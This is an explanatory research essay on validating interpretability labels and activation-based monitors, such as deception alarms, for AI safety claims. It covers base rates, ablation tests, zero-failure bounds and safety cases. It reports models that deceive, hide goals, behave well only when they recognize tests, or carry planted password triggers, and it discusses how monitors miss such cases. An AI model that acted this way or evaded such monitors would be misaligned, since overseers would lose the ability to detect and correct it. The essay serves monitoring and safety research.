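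Anthropic has also begun to use its models' internal activations to monitor their conduct. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has become more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

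These translators describe each activation separately, so they avoid one weakness of a fixed label, which assigns a direction one meaning for all inputs. Their descriptions can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training explicitly rewards descriptions only for letting the second model rebuild the activations, not for being faithful to what the activations represent.

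## What validation would license a safety claim about a labeled component?

Suppose a company has a direction labeled "deception" and uses it as an alarm. It could make at least four safety claims about the direction, and each depends on a different claim about the label:

| Safety claim | What has to be true | What to measure on natural data |
|---|---|---|
| "The alarm fires when the model deceives" | Presence | The share of deceptive cases that the alarm flags |
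| "When the alarm fires, the model is deceiving" | Exclusivity | The share of alarms that are correct |
| "The model relies on this part to deceive" | Necessity | The damage from removing it, compared with random removals |
| "Disabling this part removes the ability" | Completeness | The ability that remains without any of the labeled components |

A company rarely needs all four. A direction that tracks lying could detect lies well even if removing it did not change the model's behavior. Someone who wants to disable an ability needs completeness and needs to know what else the model would lose.

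### Measuring hits and false alarms

Researchers can test presence and exclusivity with the same data:

1. Write down what counts as a case of the function before looking at the component's activity.
2. Collect natural examples with and without the function, and choose them by their content. Examples chosen because the component was active will make it look too reliable.
3. Use some of the examples to set the alarm's threshold.
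4. On the other examples, measure the hit rate (the share of real cases flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other examples flagged).
5. Read examples from every level of activity, including some where the component was inactive.

Labels often look most accurate on the passages that activate a component most strongly. Suppose the label fits 95 of the top 100 passages but only 400 of the next 1,000. If a monitor's threshold is low enough to flag all 1,100, only 45% of the flags are correct.

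The hardest step for deception is deciding what counts as a case. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid some of the difficulty by looking for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

- The conversation contains clear evidence, such as the output of a tool the model has just used.
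- The model gives a different answer when the researchers remove whatever was pushing it to lie.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

An alarm validated this way supports a claim about false statements but not about deception in general, because a model can also mislead people with true statements.

Natural cases are scarce, but developers now have some from their own incidents. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal environments where a model had pursued misaligned actions. The system caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. Such cases are more realistic than instructed lies, but a small set is not enough to estimate the hit rate precisely. They also include only misbehavior that someone had already noticed.

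### Scores that hide a bad label

Researchers often use a single score to summarize how well a label fits, but many common scores can't distinguish a good label from a bad one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 such scores. Each is calculated from how active a unit is on each input and whether the label applies to that input.

They illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active only on pets. The test set contains pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

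| Proposed label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Of the three scores, only the overlap picks out "pet". People often check a label by reading only the inputs that activate a neuron most, which gives the percentages under "active pictures that fit the label" but can't show that "animal" is too broad.

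For an alarm, that column gives the share of alarms that are correct, and the next one gives the hit rate. Oikarinen and colleagues call the share of correct alarms "recall" and the hit rate "precision", the reverse of how people who build alarms use the words. Their terms make sense because they are judging how well a label predicts a neuron's activity.

They then devised two sanity checks. In the missing-labels test, they took a correct label and removed it from a random half of the inputs it applied to. In the extra-labels test, they added it to random inputs until it covered twice as many inputs as before. A sound score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly, and passed a score only if it fell more than 90% of the time.

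Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap, the F1-score (which combines the two percentages in the table) and the area under the precision–recall curve (which summarizes them across all thresholds). The score based only on active inputs never fell when the researchers added extra labels. Two versions of AUROC each failed one test.

Most of the failures occur because functions are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly 100 of 10,000 passages, and its label covers those passages and 100 others. The label is right about 99% of passages, but its overlap with the neuron's activity is only 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect label. Most functions that matter for safety are rare, so a report that gives only accuracy or AUROC could hide a badly wrong label.

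A good scoring method can also fail because of how the inputs are sampled. Correlation passed both tests on a uniform sample, but failed the extra-labels test when half of the inputs came from the 0.2% that activated the neuron most. Researchers often sample this way to label fewer inputs. They can still do so if they weight each input by how common such inputs are in the full data.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The framework also evaluates only descriptions of what activates a unit, so it could not have shown that the "John" neuron makes "John" more likely. It excludes attention heads because their activity isn't a single number. A researcher could apply the same scores to a head by choosing a number to represent its activity, such as the size of its output.

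### When most alarms are false

The share of correct alarms depends on how common deception is, as well as on the alarm. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of deceptive conversations and flags 1% of honest ones, and one conversation in a thousand is deceptive. Out of 100,000 conversations:

- 100 are deceptive, and the alarm flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the alarm flags 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms (about 8.7%) are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive conversations, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A claim of exclusivity therefore has to include how common the function is in the data.

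These rates are realistic. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a classifier on two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though only one had it. The classifier flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones. If one denial in a thousand were false, only about 3% of the denials it flagged would be false.

Such an alarm could still help in choosing which conversations to examine, even though one alarm doesn't mean that the model is probably lying. It reduces 100,000 conversations to about 1,100 and keeps most of the deceptive ones. If the two checks make independent errors, a second check with the same error rates would leave about 100 flagged conversations, 90 of them deceptive.

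For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A rate that low is hard to measure because some examples may be mislabeled. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong. If a test set had that many lies labeled as honest, even a perfect classifier would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%.

Developers already account for how rare attacks are when they set thresholds. Kramár and colleagues, for example, counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They were more tolerant of false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

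### Removing the labeled components

To test whether the model relies on a component, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Collect natural passages where the model needs the function, and others where it doesn't.
2. Ablate the labeled components and measure how much performance falls on both kinds of passage.
3. Do the same for many random sets of equally many components from the same layers. If the labeled set does more damage than all of 19 random sets, there is only a 5% chance that this is luck.
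4. Ablate everything of that type in those layers, to see how much damage is possible.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* provides a clear example with a small model that Xu trained on children's stories. Some training passages gave a secret code and later asked for it, so this task was part of what the model had learned to do. Xu identified four heads in the first layer and tested their role by zeroing them:

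| Heads removed | Codes recalled correctly | Loss on stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four identified heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The four heads are clearly necessary for recalling codes. Removing them damages recall nearly as much as removing the whole layer, while removing four others does no damage. The results on stories give some evidence of exclusivity, since the loss rises by about the same amount whether Xu removes the identified heads or the others. Testing single heads would have given a much weaker result, because removing the most important of the four alone still left 59.6% of codes correct.

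A large drop is stronger evidence for a necessity claim than a small drop is against one, because self-repair can hide a component's contribution. The passages that don't need the function help rule out the possibility that the component supplies something more general.

To test whether the labeled set is complete, the researcher ablates the whole set at once and checks how much of the ability is left. Without the four heads, the model still recalled 15.1% of codes. Guessing among the 512 possible codes would have given about 0.2% if they were equally common, so some other part of the model must also recall codes.

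A copy of the model that Xu trained from a different random start failed this test more clearly. Removing the heads that Xu's method had identified in layers 7 and 8 cut the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, but removing four first-layer heads the method had missed cut it to 25.1%. Someone who relied on the identified heads would have overlooked others just as important.

After ablating a labeled set, researchers should therefore search again for components that perform the function. They can lower the cut-off for the label until removing more components makes no further difference. In OLMoE, Xu found that the four heads above the usual cut-off accounted for the whole effect on copying random pairs. In Pythia 1B, three heads accounted for 94% of the effect.

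A model that fails a test after an intervention may still have the ability being tested. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A safety claim that a model has lost an ability therefore requires that determined attempts to bring it back have failed, for example with different prompts or brief retraining.

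### Crossing function with context

A label can be accurate on average but fail in some contexts. Researchers can check for this with a factorial design like the one recommended by critics of brain localizers. In this design, researchers test examples with and without the function in every relevant context, then report how the difference between the two varies across contexts.

For an alarm, a simple measure of selectivity is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The results for two of Google's classifiers for cyberattacks, which combine token scores in different ways, show why the interaction matters:

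| How the classifier combines token scores | Selectivity on short prompts | Selectivity on long prompts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 89.7 points | 12.1 points | 77.6 points |
| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 90.7 points | 95.7 points | −5.0 points |

(These figures are calculated from the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report.)

The two classifiers would have looked almost equal in a test that used only short prompts. Averaging over both lengths would have given the weighted-average classifier a selectivity of about 51 points, which is wrong for either length. The windowed classifier handles length well but still has problems in other contexts. Measured against harmless requests that resemble attacks, its selectivity was about 85 points for short prompts and 62 for conversations with several turns.

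A deception alarm should work across subjects and languages as well as lengths, and whether or not the conversation looks like a test. Covering every combination of four subjects, five languages, three lengths and these two settings takes 120 contexts, each of which needs examples with and without deception. A smaller test could start from one standard context and vary one factor at a time, which takes 11 contexts, then add the combinations that seem most likely to cause failures. It would miss any failure that occurs only in an untested combination. The safety claim should cover only the tested range and give the worst result along with the average.

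Every selected component also needs to be tested on fresh data. Kramár and colleagues trained each classifier from 100 random starting points, chose the best version using one set of prompts and reported its errors on another. The two sets shared no prompts and contained different kinds of prompts. For example, the harmless short prompts used for choosing were about subjects other than coding, while those used for the final test were all about coding. This is a stricter test than splitting one collection at random. If a researcher uses the test results to pick a different component or adjust a threshold, the test set is no longer fresh.

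### What zero failures can show

A safety test often ends without a single failure. Suppose a model produces no failures in 3,000 independent conversations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.1%. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of samples.

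*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At ten million uses a day, an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate allows up to 10,000 expected failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million samples without a failure.

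*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about tests that run each model about 2,000 times and typically find no failures: "zero is not a rate". Such a test can't show whether further training made failures rarer.

The calculation can be especially misleading for an alarm. Suppose a failure means a deceptive conversation that the alarm misses, and one conversation in a thousand is deceptive. A sample of 3,000 conversations will contain about three deceptive ones on average. It has a 5% chance of containing none, and then even an alarm that never fires would pass. To show that the alarm misses fewer than 0.1% of deceptive conversations, a researcher would need to test it on 3,000 deceptive conversations, and it would have to catch them all.

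The samples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as actual use. If a researcher writes 30 scenarios and makes 100 small variations of each, the 3,000 results may provide little more information than 30 would. The bound does not apply to kinds of conversation that were not in the sample.

Researchers can sometimes study rarer failures without collecting millions of samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce an unwanted behavior. The highest probability in a sample rose predictably as the sample grew, so they could forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast is much more informative than a count of zero failures, but it assumes that the trend continues and that future queries are of the same kind as those tested.

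### Cases that sampling misses

A model could misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, such as a password that someone planted in its training data. A sample of prompts that lacks the phrase won't reveal this failure, however large the sample is. Even when the sample includes a prompt that can trigger a failure, the failure can be too rare to show up in testing. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of unsafe outputs that occur one time in a million. If a researcher samples ten answers to such a prompt, the chance of seeing an unsafe output is about 1 in 100,000.

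Later training can also make a label outdated. Xu found that a version of GPT-2 had the same five induction heads, with nearly the same scores, before and after further training on a second collection of web pages. However, both collections were English web text and the extra training was short. Training to follow instructions or refuse requests could have a larger effect. Labels may not carry over to a model retrained from scratch, because Xu found different sets of heads for the code task in six copies of the small model. A company should therefore repeat the validation after each round of training, and treat a model trained from scratch as having no validated labels.

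A model that recognizes tests could behave well in every sample researchers collect. More tests of the same kind would narrow the error bars without fixing this problem. Samples from real use would help most, although lies are harder to identify there.

### Reading the weights and watching the model in use

Arguments based on a model's weights could cover inputs that nobody sampled. McDougall and colleagues calculated what head 10.7 of GPT-2 small would attend to if the model were predicting a given token. They did this for every token in the vocabulary, including those too rare to appear in a test set, and for 95.7% of them the head would attend to that same token. A head that attended to any matching token might give the same result, so they repeated the calculation with the current token in place of the predicted one and found a much weaker match.

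The argument from the head's weights depends on an idealized input in which each position carries information about only one token. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't completely reflect how the head works. When they restricted the head to this mechanism on web text, it explained much less of the head's effect than their looser test did. The weights show how the head would respond to a given input, but not which inputs it will receive from the rest of the model. A similar argument about a deception direction in a large model would have to cover everything that writes to that direction, which is far more than this analysis of one head covers.

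Weights are therefore most useful alongside samples. If a researcher predicts from the weights that a component will respond to some unusual input, they can build that input and test the prediction.

A different advantage of continued monitoring is that no one has to predict the failures. It can reveal a change in the false-alarm rate after an update, and it provides real cases for the next round of validation. Lindsey says Anthropic needs interpretability now partly to catch misaligned behavior as it happens, during both training and use.

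The monitor's misses are hard to find. In the example with 100,000 conversations, the alarm misses five deceptive ones among almost 99,000 unflagged conversations. If staff read 10,000 of those at random, they will find half a case on average. They would do better to look at conversations just below the threshold, user complaints and alerts from a different kind of monitor. These sources are good for finding misses, but not for estimating how many there are.

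### Does a monitor need a correct label?

One could object that an alarm doesn't need a correct label, because only its measured performance matters. A bank can use a fraud detector that nobody understands if it catches fraud and rarely blocks honest customers. This view fits a broader change in interpretability research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

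Recent results give this view some support. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their classifiers on 163,016 conversations from 28 families of data, without first working out how models represent deception. Their strongest design is a small transformer that reads activations from many tokens and six layers. In simulated tasks where an agent secretly pursued a second goal, their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.987, versus 0.977 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The classifiers also detected lies about hidden goals in a setting where an earlier study had found such classifiers ineffective.

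A component with a clear meaning may not make the best safety monitor either. Shone and Dunlap selected individual neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

We can't measure how an alarm performs on cases we haven't seen, and what we expect in those cases depends on why it works. For example, someone who knows that a smoke alarm responds to particles in the air can predict that burnt toast will set it off and that a gas leak won't, without testing either. Several deception classifiers scored well until von Klinski and colleagues tested them on answers that were true but broke an instruction. Someone who knew that the classifiers partly tracked obedience could have predicted that they would fail on those answers.

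The hidden-goal result raises the same question. The two models gave the same denial, so the classifier can't have succeeded by reading the text alone. It may have detected that one model believed its answer was false, or that training had made the goal familiar to that model, which would be true even if the model admitted to having the goal. Testing the classifier on a model that knows a lot about a goal it doesn't have would help distinguish these explanations. Most of the training data is also artificial, so the 94% hit rate may not apply to lies in ordinary use.

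The strength of the objection therefore depends on the claim. Measured performance is enough for a claim about conversations like those in the test, as long as the company keeps checking that real conversations still resemble the test ones. A claim about a new model, rare triggers or a model that tries to avoid detection needs some account of why the alarm works. The account can be incomplete, but it should predict where the alarm will fail, and researchers should test those predictions. Training on varied data can make failures less common, but it doesn't show where the remaining ones are.

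### Labels in a safety case

Evidence about a labeled component could form part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

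The case would begin with a narrow claim that evidence could support, such as "In English coding sessions of up to 100,000 tokens, this monitor flags at least 90% of knowing falsehoods by this version of the model, and at most 0.1% of honest replies." None of the tests above could support a claim as broad as "We can detect deception." The case would also have to explain why these rates are good enough, for example because staff review every alarm and other safeguards limit the damage from missed lies.

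Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (2026) gives the example of a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim. Using a probe-task score to support a claim about natural data creates this mismatch. Other likely defeaters are that the monitor responds to test-like wording, that the researchers chose the threshold on the test set, or that the model has had more training since.

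According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team should gather evidence on each defeater and either refute or sustain it. If the factorial test shows no difference between test-like and realistic conversations, that result helps refute the defeater about wording. If the test shows a large difference, the team has to change the argument or the system, perhaps by narrowing the claim or adding a second monitor.

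A label that is only approximately right can still be used in a safety argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers list the simplifications they rely on and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. "This direction represents deception" may be true enough for choosing which conversations staff should read, but not for concluding that a model has no hidden goals. Decision-makers would also state what they don't understand and whether it matters. The proposal has had only two trials, one with a fictional robotics company, and nobody has yet tried its tests of decision-makers' understanding.

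According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines also require another member of staff to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and they let each senior reviewer veto the training run. The company must have a plan for pausing all affected training if a new finding could invalidate the case. If the case relies on a labeled component, such a finding could be that the monitor misses most lies in some context, or that a second set of components performs the same function.
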